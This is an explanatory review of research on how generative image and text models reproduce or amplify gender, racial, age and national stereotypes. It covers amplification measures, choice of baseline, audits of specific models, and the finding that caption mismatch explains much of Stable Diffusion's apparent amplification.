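# How generative models amplify stereotypes: learned correlations, feedback loops and attempts to correct them

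## What does it mean for a generative model to amplify a stereotype?

A generative model is a program that produces new text or images in response to a request, called a prompt. Stable Diffusion and DALL-E produce images, and the models behind ChatGPT write text. They all learn from very large collections of existing material, much of it from the web. This material contains stereotypes, which *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) defines as generalizations about social groups. If most of the engineers in the training pictures are men, the model will mostly produce men when someone asks for an engineer. Many researchers have reported that models also amplify stereotypes, meaning that they show engineers as men more often than one would expect from the training pictures or from the profession itself.

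People often conflate three claims about generative models and stereotypes. The first is that a model shows a stereotype. The second is that it exaggerates the stereotype in its training data. The third is that the exaggeration compounds over time, because the model's outputs become training data or change what people expect to see. Each claim needs its own evidence. If a model generates a page of images of engineers and all of them are men, that establishes only the first claim.

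### From a prompt to an output

A trained model defines a probability distribution over possible outputs. *A Taxonomy of the Biases of the Images* (2024) writes it as p(Y | X, θ), where Y is the image, X is the prompt and θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers adjusted during training to encode patterns in the data. The model produces an image by sampling, which means drawing one Y from that distribution. Sending the same prompt a hundred times therefore produces a hundred different images, and a stereotype shows up in the proportions across them, rarely in any single image.

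Many image generators, including Stable Diffusion, are diffusion models. During training, a program adds random noise to each training image in small steps until only noise remains, and a neural network learns to estimate the noise at every stage, using the caption as a guide. *How I Met Your Bias* (Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues, 2026) describes generation as the reverse process, which starts from pure noise, subtracts part of the noise that the network estimates, and repeats. Early versions needed about a thousand steps, and later ones can use as few as 20. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes this process as gradually refining coarse structure into fine detail. The prompt guides the noise estimate at each step, and different starting noise produces a different picture.

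A language model generates text one word (strictly, one fragment of a word) at a time. Given "Mary had a little", it assigns a probability to every possible next word, with "lamb" near the top. This example is from *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. The program adds one of the likely words to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. In a story about an engineer, the model may give "his" a higher probability than "her". Once "his" is in the text, masculine words become more likely in later sentences.

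A correlation in the training data becomes a default when the prompt is underspecified, meaning that it leaves an attribute unstated. "A photo of an engineer" does not mention gender, so the model fills it in from whatever went with "engineer" in training. Text can sometimes leave gender out. Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024), in *Online images amplify gender bias*, point out that a sentence about a doctor administering a test need not reveal the doctor's gender, whereas a picture of the doctor gives visible cues. Models also have defaults for attributes other than gender. *Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025) gives the example of "a wedding cake", which may always come out tall, tiered and white.

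Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *IMPLICIT-Bench*, asked four image models for a bride beside a groom at an outdoor ceremony, and every model returned a white couple. Across a larger set of prompts that left the attribute open, one of the four, Qwen-Image, showed the stereotype in 52% of images and its opposite in 5%. However, Dai and colleagues kept only the 1,831 of 4,705 candidate scenes where Qwen-Image already leaned towards the stereotype, so the 52% measures how strong a default is where one exists. Before that selection, about a third of the scenes leaned that way.

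Sometimes a system fills in missing details before the image model starts. Some systems pass the user's prompt through a language model that rewrites it in more detail. *Aligned but Stereotypical* (2025) documents one such rewrite, in which "a cab driver" becomes an experienced driver with golden light on "his weathered face", although the user hadn't specified the driver's gender.

### Reproduction, amplification and the choice of baseline

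A stereotyped association is a link between a social group and a trait, role or setting that appears in a model's outputs when the prompt doesn't specify the group. Amplification means that the association is stronger in the outputs than in some stated baseline. If it is equally strong in both, the model is reproducing the association. Stating the baseline is important because, as Roos and colleagues warn, the term "amplification" takes a comparison for granted, and that comparison is often not with the training data.

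A model that only reproduces the stereotypes in its training data can still be biased. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2022) explains that, for image classifiers, an amplification score of zero means that the predictions are as biased as the data, which may be very biased.

Researchers use three baselines: the training data, real-world statistics and an equal split. Take an invented occupation in which women make up 40% of the workforce, 25% of the people in the training images and 10% of the people in the model's outputs. With the training images as the baseline, a common measure, which Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, apply to occupations, is

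*A* = |*G* − 50| − |*T* − 50|

where *G* is the percentage of women in the generated images and *T* the percentage in the training images. Each term is a distance from an even split, so *A* is positive when the outputs lie further from even than the training images do. For the invented occupation, |10 − 50| − |25 − 50| = 40 − 25 = 15 points. The same sum works with another baseline in place of *T*. The table does this for the model as it stands and for two imaginary versions of it that produce more women.

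| Baseline | Outputs 10% women | Outputs 30% women | Outputs 40% women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training images (25% women) | +15 | −5 | −15 |
| Workforce (40% women) | +30 | +10 | 0 |
| Equal split (50% women) | +40 | +20 | +10 |

At 10%, the choice between the training data and the workforce as a baseline affects only the size of the measured difference. At 30%, it also affects the direction, because the model's output is less stereotyped than its training data but more stereotyped than the workforce. Whether the model counts as an amplifier then depends on the baseline.

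This also happens with real data. In the 2024 study, Guilbeault and colleagues matched 685 occupations between Google Images and US labour statistics. Converted to percentages, the average occupation was about 54% male in the official figures and between 57 and 58% male in Google's pictures. A model that copied such pictures faithfully would reproduce its training data but amplify the labour market's male skew. The mismatch is starker for age. In the 2025 paper, Guilbeault and colleagues found no systematic age difference between women and men in the US workforce, yet online images consistently present women as younger. In production and service work, women were older than men in the census but younger in the pictures.

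The choice of baseline also changes what a study measures. Seshadri and colleagues note that comparing a model's output with its training data tests the model, while comparing it with the real world tests the data and the model together. The choice often depends on what data researchers can get. Outsiders can search LAION, the public collection of web images behind Stable Diffusion, but they usually have much less information about commercial systems. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* (2025), for example, lists broad sources such as public internet data, material from partners, and information from users and trainers, which is not enough to work out *T* for any occupation. Labour statistics are public, and *Smiling Women Pitching Down* (2023) compared 15,300 DALL-E 2 images of 153 occupations with both census figures and Google Images, a rough stand-in for web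 data. Using an equal split as the baseline requires no data, but it assumes a view about what pictures ought to show, and people dispute what the right target is.

Even with a single baseline, saying that "models amplify stereotypes" can oversimplify the results. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (Contreras, 2025), from the evaluation company Aymara, compared 965 images from commercial generators with labour data and concluded that the models amplify occupational stereotypes. The models did exaggerate the stereotype for typically male jobs, where 93.0% of images showed men, compared with about 81% of US workers. But they slightly weakened it for typically female jobs, where 22.5% of images showed men, compared with 17% of the workforce. For jobs with no strong gender association, 68.3% of images showed men, although men hold about half of those jobs.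 A general bias towards men would explain all three results at least as well as an exaggeration of stereotypes.

*Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also found mixed results when it compared ten models with real-world effects on outcomes such as salary and diabetes. The models amplified 15 to 44% of the effects and dampened or reversed others.

### Where the measure came from

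Researchers were measuring amplification before today's image generators existed. *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) studied models that recognise what is happening in a photograph and who is doing it. Women were 67% of the cooks in the training photographs, but the trained model labelled 84% of the cooks in new photographs as women. Gender skew grew by an average of 5.0 percentage points across activities, and by 3.6 points in a second model that labelled objects. Fewer than half of the activities showed any amplification, and those that were already more skewed tended to show more.

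For each activity, Zhao and colleagues calculated the share of people who belonged to a given gender, then subtracted the share in the training set from the share in the model's predictions. By this measure, a model amplifies bias only if its predictions depart from its training data. The survey *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) notes the advantage of defining bias without assuming that parity is the goal.

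Recognition differs from generation in one respect that matters here. A recognition model has to settle on an answer for each photograph, and when the picture is unclear, betting on the majority is a good way to be right. Do that often enough and the majority grows. A generator samples instead. If it had learned the distribution behind the invented occupation perfectly, a quarter of its pictures would show women and *A* would be zero. Amplification in a generator is therefore a puzzle, and Seshadri and colleagues put it in those terms: why would a model that learns to fit its data intensify the biases in it? (For Stable Diffusion, they trace much of the apparent effect to differences between training captions and test prompts.)

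### What the measure misses

*A* measures how far an association is from an even split, but not in which direction. If the training images are 25% female and the outputs 75% female, *A* is 25 − 25 = 0, the same score as for a perfect copy. Real systems do reverse associations. Hammad and Sowah (2025), in *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, found women in 78% of DALL-E 3's images of a CEO, while two Stable Diffusion models produced only men. OpenAI's system rewrote the prompts before generating the images. Seshadri and colleagues sensibly exclude occupations that change direction, so their average covers only occupations in which the majority gender stayed the same.

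The training data also limits how large *A* can be. If women appear in 2% of the training images for an occupation, *A* can be at most two percentage points, even if the model generates no women at all. A small *A* can therefore occur alongside a near-total absence of women.

Using 50% as the dividing line can also misclassify an association when one group is more common in the data. Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, found an example in the object data that Zhao and colleagues had used. Men appear in 56% of the pictures with an oven, so a 50% rule associates ovens with men. But men outnumber women by about two and a half to one in the whole collection, so ovens appear with women more often than chance would predict. The model underpredicted men with ovens, and the older measure scored this as a reduction in bias. *A* has the same weakness because it also measures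 from 50.

Researchers then have to classify the gender of the people in each picture, usually with a model. Seshadri and colleagues used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to assign one of two genders from appearance, and kept only images where it was at least 90% confident. This method leaves out non-binary people, and appearance is a poor guide to anyone's identity. Small errors can also change the result a lot. Wang and Russakovsky noticed that the object-labelling model predicted "man" for 75.6% of images when the true figure was 71.2%. When they adjusted the model's decision threshold so that the two figures matched, the measured amplification fell from 0.040 to 0.001.

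Using the same classifier for training and generated images helps but does not remove the problem. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, trained generators that take no prompt on photographs of celebrities, then labelled the real and generated faces with the same classifier. The average shift settled at 0.71 percentage points for clear-cut attributes but never fell below 3.25 for attributes that come in degrees. Many images with attributes that come in degrees sit close to the classifier's dividing line, so a slight change in the pictures moves many of them across it. A difference of a few points between training images and outputs is therefore weak evidence of amplification unless the study also reports how the classifier labels images near the line.

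### Where an association can strengthen

A single model can strengthen an association, making it stronger in the model's samples than in its training data. Training may cause this, and so may the sampling procedure. Roos and colleagues could increase or reduce a bias in already trained diffusion models by changing only the sampling settings.

Amplification can also grow when people reuse outputs as training data. Suppose that pictures from the invented model, 10% of which show women, make up a fifth of the next model's training images, and that women appear in 25% of the rest. Women then appear in 22% of the new training set, so the next model starts from a more skewed baseline even before it adds any skew of its own. The size of the effect depends on the share of generated pictures and on whether anyone filters or rebalances them.

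The last way a model can amplify a stereotype is by strengthening it in the people who see the model's output. In an experiment with 423 participants, Guilbeault and colleagues had some look up occupations in Google Images and others in Google News, and those who searched for images had stronger gender associations afterward. The images were search results, not generated pictures, so the experiment shows only that images can shift beliefs in this way.

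Strictly, amplification is self-reinforcing only when a model's outputs affect later outputs, though writers often use the term more broadly. A fixed image model doesn't reinforce its own bias, however skewed it is, because generating ninety-nine male engineers doesn't make the hundredth more likely to be a man. In generated text, an early "he" does affect later words in the same passage, but it normally doesn't carry over to a new conversation. Generated pictures become self-reinforcing once a developer trains a later model on them. They can also change people's beliefs, but this is self-reinforcing only if those beliefs then influence a model's training, for instance through the photographs people publish, the captions they write or the outputs they reward.

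## Which stereotypes do current models produce, in images and in text?

To audit a generative model, researchers usually give it the same underspecified prompts many times and count who appears in the outputs. Most who look for amplification compare these counts with workforce or population statistics, which can show that a model exaggerates real-world disparities but not whether it exaggerates those in its training data.

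*Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (Bianchi, Kalluri et al., 2023) reported that generated pictures of occupations exaggerated existing gender and racial gaps. *Stable Bias* (Luccioni, Akiki et al., 2023) found differences between occupations without labelling anyone in the pictures by gender or race. Both teams compared their results with census data. Bianchi's team used 10 prompts with 100 images each, and Luccioni's used 146 prompts with 30 images each, according to *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham et al., 2026).

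### Gender in everyday scenes

Most early audits looked at occupations. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) covered more of daily life, using 3,217 gender-neutral prompts about 1,405 activities, 737 places (which the paper calls contexts), 500 objects and 575 occupations. Each prompt had five wordings, beginning with "a person", "an individual", "someone", "a friend" or "a colleague". Five models (Flux, Flux-Schnell and three versions of Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5) each produced 40 images for each wording of each prompt, about 3.2 million in all.

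One program then cropped the picture around each person, and a second model labelled each crop as female, male or unclear. Without cropping, a kitchen or workshop in the background could have influenced the label. The second model matched human labels on 228 of 229 photographs. Girrbach and colleagues discarded images with no person, no clear gender, or both men and women, which left 2,293,295 images.

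Women appeared in 88% of images of baby care, 85% of crafts and 83% of shopping, but in 2% of images of football, 3% of mowing, 8% of car maintenance and 9% of computer gaming. For housework, they appeared in 68% of laundry images and 66% of dishwashing images, but in 5% of images of household jobs done outdoors. Women appeared in fewer than half the images for most activities related to paid work, including 34% for ordinary work and 24% for making money. Teaching, at 63%, was one of the few exceptions.

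Places were more skewed towards men than activities were. Women were a majority in schools (68%) and childcare settings (60%), but only about 7% of the people in places related to cars or baseball. Objects had the weakest associations. The typical object appeared with women about 40% of the time, ranging from 21% for metal objects to 83% for underwear and swimwear. Some results didn't follow human stereotypes. Instruments overall appeared with men in 73% of images, although the flute and the violin, which people tend to associate with women, were the instruments shown most often with women.

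The gender imbalance was most extreme for occupations. Women made up 96% of the people the models generated in nursing jobs and about 1% or less of those in installation, construction and woodworking. The order of occupations by share of women was similar across the five models, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.95, so a stereotype found in one model probably exists in the others.

Occupations were also the only category in which Girrbach and colleagues could test for amplification. US workforce figures covered 365 occupations. Men held most of the jobs in 187 of them, and women in 178. The table gives the share of occupations in which the majority gender was more common in the images than in the workforce.

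| Model | Mostly male occupations that became more male | Mostly female occupations that became more female |
|---|---|---|
| Flux | 86% | 61% |
| Flux-Schnell | 88% | 63% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 85% | 53% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 79% | 42% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 82% | 41% |

All five models exaggerated the male majority in most male occupations. Results for female occupations were mixed, and two of the Stable Diffusion models weakened the stereotype more often than they strengthened it. These counts reflect only the direction of a change, so a shift of one point counts as much as a shift of forty. A reversed stereotype also counts as a weakened one. For example, women are about 40% of US dentists, but three of the five models produced women in at least 70% of their images of dentists.

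Girrbach and colleagues suspect that the models also amplify stereotypes about activities, places and objects. They had no comparable statistics for these, so their evidence shows that the models produce such stereotypes but not whether they amplify them.

*Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) also finds a general lean towards men, comparing four generations of Stable Diffusion on 20 occupations, with 100 images for each. On average, the share of women fell short of the US workforce figure by 27.1 percentage points in version 1.5, 27.6 in version 2.1, 31.2 in SDXL and 20.4 in version 3 Medium. The shortfall was larger in jobs associated with women, at 45.9 points for SDXL, whereas exaggerating the stereotype would have produced too many women in those jobs.

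The same study shows how much a workforce baseline can depend on which occupations are grouped together. Its baseline for "cleaner" is 46% women, an average of the official categories for janitors (about 29% women) and for maids and housekeepers (about 89%). A model that produced 40% women would be slightly below the average, well below the figure for maids and housekeepers, and above the figure for janitors.

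Averages and correlations can also make a model look more accurate than it is. In the audit of 13 commercial models described earlier, Contreras found a correlation of 0.87 between the share of men in each profession's images and in US labour data. The share of men in the images was on average only 2.9 points lower than in global labour data, but the standard deviation of that difference was 17.7 points, so large errors in opposite directions cancelled out. A high correlation doesn't rule out exaggeration either, because it would still be perfect if a model doubled every profession's distance from an even split.

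### The default person

Some audits use prompts that leave out the occupation too and request only a human being. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestrio (2026) generated 3,200 images with Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, using the prompts "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone". A classifier labelled 96.4% of the people as white, and it labelled no one in Gemini's 1,600 images as Black or Asian.

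The two systems had opposite gender defaults, with women in 93.7% of Gemini's images and men in 70.6% of GPT Image's. GPT Image's results depended heavily on the prompt's wording, with 99.2% men for "a human being" but 72.5% women for "someone". Balestrio didn't compare these figures with any population, so the audit documents defaults but doesn't measure amplification. Still, 96% is far above the white share of the US or world population.

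*Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) compares faces generated by eight Western and Chinese models with the world population. Four of the models produced too many men, two produced more than 80% women, and two came close to balance. On age, all eight skewed the same way, producing far too few children and older adults. In six of them, people aged 20 to 39 made up more than 80% of the faces.

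For race, Mucher and colleagues used the US census. They asked three models for a person with a given job, from a given place or with a given surname, using 50 examples of each and 100 images per prompt. A Google language model then sorted the faces into racial categories. To compare the images with the census, they calculated the total variation distance,

*TVD* = ½ Σ |*P*(*x*) − *Q*(*x*)|

where *P*(*x*) is the share of racial group *x* in the images and *Q*(*x*) its share in the census. A distance of 0.31 means that 31 images in every hundred would have to show someone from a different group for the two to match. Flux Schnell averaged 0.310, Google's Imagen 4 Fast 0.312, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo 0.452.

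All three models underrepresented Black people. Imagen showed a smaller share of Black people than the census for every prompt where the census share exceeded 5%, including "a person from Baltimore", and the classifier labelled someone as Black in only 172 of its 15,000 images. Imagen and Flux also showed too many white people, which amplifies the existing majority. Stable Diffusion showed too few white people and too many Asian people, for instance as CEOs and actors. It had the worst score of the three but also the widest range of skin tones, and Mucher and colleagues point out that its racial mix is closer to the world's population than to America's.

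They also measured how much the faces resembled one another. In all three models, the faces labelled Black were more alike than those of other groups, a kind of stereotyping that can't be detected by counting the faces in each group. The results for Hispanic people are less reliable, because the human raters and the classifier often disagreed about which faces were Hispanic.

Comparing a model's output with an equal split between groups gives the least information about amplification. *EmergencyBias* (2026) makes this comparison for emergency scenes from seven models, including GPT-Image-1.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Image. It finds that all seven deviate from an equal split on gender, age and skin tone, with the largest average gap for gender. But a model that reproduced the real mix of ages at emergencies would also fail this test.

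### Nationality and culture

Stereotypes about countries often involve objects and scenery, so researchers look for them by analysing words. In *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) adapted 280 everyday prompts, such as "a living room", to 31 combinations of language and place. They sent the resulting 8,960 prompts to DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT-Image-1.5. All three systems rewrite a prompt before generating an image, and the researchers looked for words that the systems often added for one country but rarely for others.

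For Finland the added words included "snow", "pine" and "birch", even when the prompt was about advertising or politics. For Egypt they included "pyramid" and "sphinx", for Mexico "sombrero" and "mariachi", and for Switzerland "chalet" and "fondue". In the Swiss and Nordic versions, 77 to 96% of the rewritten prompts contained at least one of the ten most distinctive words. Prompts that mentioned the United States stayed closest to the versions that named no country.

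Urman and colleagues then tested whether the rewriting caused the stereotyped pictures. They gave the original and rewritten prompts for four English-speaking contexts to two image models that don't rewrite prompts. For Australia, kangaroos and the outback stood out only in images from the rewritten prompts. For India, the original prompts already produced bindis and dhotis, and the rewritten ones added marigolds and the Taj Mahal. The study therefore measures amplification against an unusual baseline, the same image model without the rewriting step. It has no data on how common things like fondue are in Swiss life, so it can't measure whether the images exaggerate reality.

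Results can depend heavily on which stereotypes a study's list includes. *SoS* (2026) checks images from prompts in different languages against an existing catalogue of national stereotypes. Images that FLUX made from Chinese prompts covered 61.9% of the visual stereotypes listed for China, and those from Finnish prompts covered none of those listed for Finland. But the catalogue has only one visual stereotype for Finland, the sauna, so pictures full of snow and birch trees would also have scored zero.

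### Comics and video

Newer systems can draw whole stories, and the format affects how often stereotypes appear. *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (2026) gives models short situations involving two people and records how often the picture follows a stereotype. For English prompts, OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 did so in 18% of photographs, 29% of storyboards and 40% of comics. For Korean prompts, the rates were 28%, 36% and 49%. Google's Nano Banana 2 also had its lowest rates for photographs and its highest for comics. The study doesn't compare these rates with real behaviour, so they are evidence that the models produce stereotypes but not that they amplify them.

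For *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora*, Sun, Saxon and colleagues (2026) made 3,660 five-second video clips with the first version of OpenAI's Sora. They used the image-matching model CLIP to measure whether the clips of an occupation looked more like clips of men or of women, and of white or of Black people. Across 17 occupations, the strength of these associations closely followed the gender and racial makeup of the US workforce, with correlations of 0.93 for gender and 0.83 for race. These correlations do not show whether Sora widened the workforce's existing gaps.

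Sun and colleagues also compared clips of people with clips made from pleasant words, such as "love", and unpleasant ones, such as "filth". Clips of white people were closer to the pleasant set than clips of Black people by 1.13 standard deviations, where anything above 0.8 counts as large. This stereotype has no obvious real-world baseline. One weakness of the measure is that it found only a small to medium association for three male-dominated jobs, even though human raters saw a man in more than 27 of the 30 clips. The researchers attribute this to work clothes, which affect the comparison as well as gender does.

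### Animal stories

The best comparison between language models and people comes from stories about talking animals. Melanie Walsh of the University of Washington began by analyzing 300 popular children's books, according to *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (UW News, 2026). The majority of the 13 most common animals were usually male. Cats, ducks and birds were female slightly more often than male, while frogs and wolves were male more than 90% of the time.

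Walsh and journalists at *The Pudding*, a data journalism site, then asked 1,327 people to continue a story in which an animal says "I must go to the river". This time, participants made every animal male more often than female, including cats and birds.

Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026), in *Neutrality Bites*, gave nearly the same task to six language models. They varied the animal, the destination and the temperature, a setting that controls how random the text is, and collected 23,800 completions. They used pronouns to identify each animal's gender. The animal was "it" or had no pronoun in 57% of the stories, was male in 41% and was female in 2%. More than half of the 513 female characters were cats. Temperature and destination made little difference overall, but the models differed widely.

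| Source of the stories | Female | Male | Neutral or no pronoun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.8% | 34.3% | 62.0% |
| Olmo 3 | 3.2% | 11.5% | 85.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.8% | 40.2% | 57.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 1.8% | 65.2% | 33.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.7% | 62.7% | 35.6% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.2% | 27.9% | 71.9% |
| All six models, river stories only | 2.8% | 31.6% | 65.6% |
| People (river stories) | 13.4% | 39.8% | 46.7% |

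All six models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for newer ones.

Finkley and colleagues write that the models were six times less likely than people to create a female character. They compared the models' stories, which used four destinations, to a survey that used only the river. With the river stories alone, the ratio is about five.

Whether the models amplified the human bias depends on the measure. Their river stories had fewer male characters than people's, and the gap between male and female characters was about the same, 29 percentage points for the models and 26 for people. But among stories that gave the animal a gender, 92% of the models' characters were male, compared with 75% of people's. Female characters were clearly scarce by all of these measures. The human baseline is limited because the participants were readers of *The Pudding* who responded to an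 invitation on social media or by email.

Finkley and colleagues hypothesize that developers have steered their models towards neutral language to avoid gender bias, and that this has removed most of the female characters while leaving many of the male ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 made the animal male far more often than its GPT-4o did, which fits the idea that later training matters. Finkley and colleagues accept that differences in training data or architecture could also explain the contrast.

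A simpler explanation for some of the neutrality is that "it" is a normal English pronoun for an animal. People also avoided gender in almost half of their stories, including 64% of those about birds. The researchers had picked animals partly because they expected developers not to have adjusted their models for such stories. Most of the models are proprietary, and as Walsh told UW News, "we can only poke at them from the outside". But Olmo 3's developers release it openly, so someone could compare versions from before and after the later stages of training.

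### Jobs and health in generated text

When language models write about people at work, gender stereotypes are often weaker than in images, and sometimes they reverse. In *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations*, Dimgba, Oba and colleagues (2025) had models write stories about people in 25 occupations. The gap between women and men was only about 2%, with slightly more women, even before any attempt to reduce it. Gaps between ethnic groups were larger, at over 10%. These gaps are measured against an equal split, so a model that scores well on a mostly male occupation shows a smaller share of men than the occupation really has.

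*Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) uses US labour data instead, and asks four models to invent workers in 41 occupations. The models weakened some occupational stereotypes and amplified others. On average, women were somewhat more common among the invented workers than in the real workforce, including in professional jobs, but the models made truck driving, construction and electrical work even more male than they are. The distortions were larger for race. All four models exaggerated the share of housekeepers who are Hispanic, by about 48 percentage points, and produced too few white and Black workers overall.

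*Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, the May 2026 audit by Drago Plečko mentioned earlier, tests whether language models link race or sex to an outcome more strongly than real data do. The real data come from three 2023 US surveys on drug use, health and income, with 8,192 respondents drawn from each.

For drug use, Plečko took the race, sex and age of a real survey respondent and asked a model to write a story about a person with those traits, mentioning their education, their income and whether they smoked marijuana every month. A second model extracted these details from the story. Repeating this for every respondent produced a simulated survey to compare with the real one.

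Plečko then divided the difference between groups into three parts. In the marijuana example, one part is the direct effect of race with the other factors held fixed, another runs through education and income, and the last comes from differences in age and sex. Plečko measured each part three times. The model supplied only the outcome the first time, education and income as well the second time, and every detail the third time. Across three surveys, this gives 27 effects per model.

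The 15 to 44% of effects given earlier as amplified pointed the same way as in the survey but were larger. Depending on the model, another 30 to 59% were smaller and 7 to 44% pointed the opposite way. Averaged over the ten models, about a third of the effects were amplified, just under half were smaller and a fifth were reversed. The classification has no minimum size, so even a trivial increase counts as amplification. Models from the same developer were no more alike than expected by chance, unlike the image models in Girrbach's study, which largely agreed with one another.

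A reversal can create a stereotype or hide a real disparity. In the drug survey, Black and Hispanic people were 3.8 percentage points less likely than comparable white people to use marijuana monthly. In stories by Google's Gemma 3 27B, they were 4.3 points more likely, so the model introduced a stereotype that the survey contradicts. In the health survey, the direct effect of belonging to one of these groups was to raise diabetes risk by 5.7 points. In the output of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 27B, the effect was to lower it by 1.8 points, so anyone relying on that output would miss a real health gap.

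## Do models exaggerate their training data, or only copy it?

In principle, training should discourage a model from exaggerating its data. Suppose that women appear in a share *t* of the training examples for an occupation, and that a model produces a woman with probability *g*. A language model learns by reducing a quantity called the loss, which for a single choice between two groups averages

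loss = −*t* log *g* − (1 − *t*) log(1 − *g*)

If the minority's share of the training data, *t*, is 0.25, the loss is 0.56 when the model's share, *g*, is also 0.25, and 0.65 when *g* is 0.10. A model that exaggerates the majority therefore scores worse on its training task. Image diffusion models use a different loss formula, but perfect training would also produce outputs in the same proportions as the data.

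If a model seems to exaggerate its training data, either training or sampling has failed to reproduce the data's distribution, or researchers have compared the outputs with the wrong part of the data. For Stable Diffusion, most of the apparent exaggeration comes from the comparison.

### Comparing Stable Diffusion with its training images

Seshadri and colleagues studied versions 1.4 and 1.5 of Stable Diffusion, which were trained on the English part of LAION, about 2.3 billion captioned images. They chose 62 occupations, some mostly male in the training data (engineer), some fairly balanced (journalist) and some mostly female (receptionist). For each, they randomly sampled 500 training images whose captions named the occupation.

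They then generated 500 images of each occupation with each of four prompts, or 124,000 images in total. The prompts asked for a photo of the person's face, a portrait photo, a photo of the person smiling and a photo of the person at work. CLIP's gender labels matched the majority view of seven human raters on 98% of the 200 images checked.

On the measure *A*, version 1.4's images were on average 12.57 points further from an even split than the training images, which looks like strong amplification. But the training captions were often very different from the prompts, so Seshadri and colleagues repeated the comparison using training images with captions more similar to the prompts.

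They did this in two ways. First, they dropped every caption that stated a gender through a word such as "woman", a pronoun or a first name. Second, they searched all the captions that named the occupation and kept the 500 closest to the prompt, using a language model that turns each sentence into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The average similarity between captions and prompts rose from 0.385 to 0.704, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Only the baseline changed, since the generated images stayed the same.

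| Training images used as the baseline | Version 1.4 | Version 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Any caption that names the occupation | 12.57 | 12.07 |
| Captions that state no gender | 8.66 | 7.97 |
| Captions closest to the prompt | 6.76 | 6.01 |
| Closest captions that state no gender | 4.35 | 3.59 |

With both corrections, about two thirds of the apparent amplification disappears.

Seshadri and colleagues also tried changing the prompts instead of the baseline. They gave the model the original training captions word for word and generated ten images from each. Average amplification fell to 0.68 points, partly because many captions state a gender, and the model matched it more than 98% of the time. For captions that didn't state a gender, amplification was 2.05 points. Both values are small but still statistically above zero.

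### Why captions and prompts differ

Images of mechanics show how the mismatch arises. Women were 17.6% of the mechanics in the training sample. The captions stated gender for 68% of the female mechanics but only 30% of the male ones, presumably because people find a woman in this job worth remarking on. Out of 1,000 images, 176 would show women and 824 men. Removing those whose captions state a gender leaves about 56 women and 577 men, so women make up only 9% of the remaining mechanics.

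A prompt such as "a photo of a mechanic" doesn't state a gender, so it should be compared with captions that don't either. If the model has learned its data perfectly, it should produce about 9% women for this prompt. Comparing that result with 17.6% would make a faithful copy look like an exaggeration. The pattern extends to other occupations. More than half of all the captions stated a gender, and captions tended to mention women less often in occupations where women were more common.

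Seshadri and colleagues give a simple illustration using images of engineers. Women appear in 25% of the training images and 10% of the generated ones. But they appear in 40% of the training images whose captions state a gender and 10% of those whose captions don't. The prompt doesn't state a gender either, so the model's output matches the training images with the most similar captions. Seshadri and colleagues compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in combined data disappears or reverses within the subgroups.

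The detailed results are less clear-cut than the illustration. They put women at 20.6% of engineers in the training sample. Version 1.5 produced 10.6% women when asked for an engineer's face and under 2% for the other three prompts. Version 1.4 produced between 0 and 2.6% for all four. If women are about 10% of the engineers in gender-neutral captions, most of these results still show some exaggeration.

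Words with several meanings cause another mismatch. "President" in a training caption might refer to the head of a company, a charity or a basketball team, but the model usually drew a head of state. Captions also used "teacher" for guitar and yoga teachers, while the model drew people in classrooms. Choosing the captions closest to the prompt removed many of these cases.

People can reasonably disagree about whether the caption effect should count as amplification. Someone who types "engineer" gets fewer women than appear in the web's captioned pictures of engineers, even though the model has accurately copied one kind of caption. But the effect isn't evidence that training strengthened an association, although many people read the uncorrected figure that way. The survey *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) still uses the fall from 25% to 10% women among engineers as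 its example of amplification, without correcting for captions.

### What the captions leave unexplained

After both corrections, version 1.4 still had 4.35 points of amplification, but the amount depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. It was 1.11 points for "a photo of the face of" someone in the occupation and 8.72 for "a portrait photo of" them. The amplification was statistically distinguishable from zero for the portrait and work prompts, but not for the face and smiling prompts. Results for a single occupation could also vary widely with the wording. Women appeared in 35.3% of the pictures of a mechanic at work, but in less than 2% for each of the other mechanic prompts.

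The average leaves out occupations whose majority gender switched, so it misses some large changes. Women were 30.2% of the surgeons in the training images but 82.5% of those in version 1.4's face pictures. Supervisors went from 65.2% women in the training images to between 5% and 18% in the generated ones. Seshadri and colleagues don't have an explanation for these reversals.

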